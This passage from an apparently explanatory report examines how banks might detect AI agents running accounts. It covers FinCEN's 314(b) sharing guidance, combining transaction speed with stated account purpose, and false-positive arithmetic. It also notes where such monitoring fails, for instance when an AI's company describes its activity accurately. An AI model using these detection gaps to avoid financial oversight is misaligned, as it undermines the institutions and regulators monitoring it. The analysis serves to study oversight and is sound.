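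The law also limits what banks can share. In June 2026 FinCEN updated its guidance on section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets financial institutions exchange information about suspected crime. The U.S. Treasury's examples of such information include IP addresses, logins from distant places, and newly added payees followed by large transfers. Pape (2026), in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, reports that the Bank Policy Institute welcomed the change but wants Congress to write the protection into law.

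Several of these details could help a bank recognise an agent. But the guidance covers suspected fraud, money laundering, terrorist financing and other specified crimes, so a bank that suspected only that an AI was lawfully building wealth would have no clear basis under this provision for asking the broker about it.

### Speed alongside other signs

Speed is a much more useful sign when a bank combines it with other information. Zhang and colleagues argue that no single sign is enough to identify a mule, because mule accounts often look legitimate until the bank considers several kinds of information together. The same is probably true of an AI's account.

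In the calculation based on the Indian data, the detector flagged about nine AIs and 4,950 other accounts. Suppose the bank then compares each flagged account's activity with its stated purpose and finds a conflict for half of the AIs and 1% of the others. That leaves between four and five AIs among roughly 54 accounts, so about one in 12 of the remaining flags is correct, but the check has also dropped half of the AIs the detector caught.

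This result depends on the two signs being largely independent. Customers who move money unusually fast may also be more likely to have an out-of-date account purpose on file. If 10% of the innocent flagged accounts conflicted with their stated purpose, only about one in 110 of the accounts showing both signs would be correctly flagged.

A mismatch between an account's activity and what the bank expects would often be visible without measuring speed. If a student's account starts to receive $60,000 a month from software companies, the amount and the payers are reason enough to ask questions. Measuring speed helps most when the amount and the payers look right. For example, a company might open an account to set money aside for taxes and tell the bank to expect $60,000 a month. The money arrives as expected, but every deposit leaves within an hour. Turnover and dwell time would reveal a mismatch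 that the size and source of the payments would not.

Very few honest customers empty a tax reserve within an hour, so the false-alarm rate could also be much lower than for ordinary business accounts, and the bank would have a specific question to ask. But if an AI's company described its business and transfers accurately, the bank would find no conflict between that description and the account activity.
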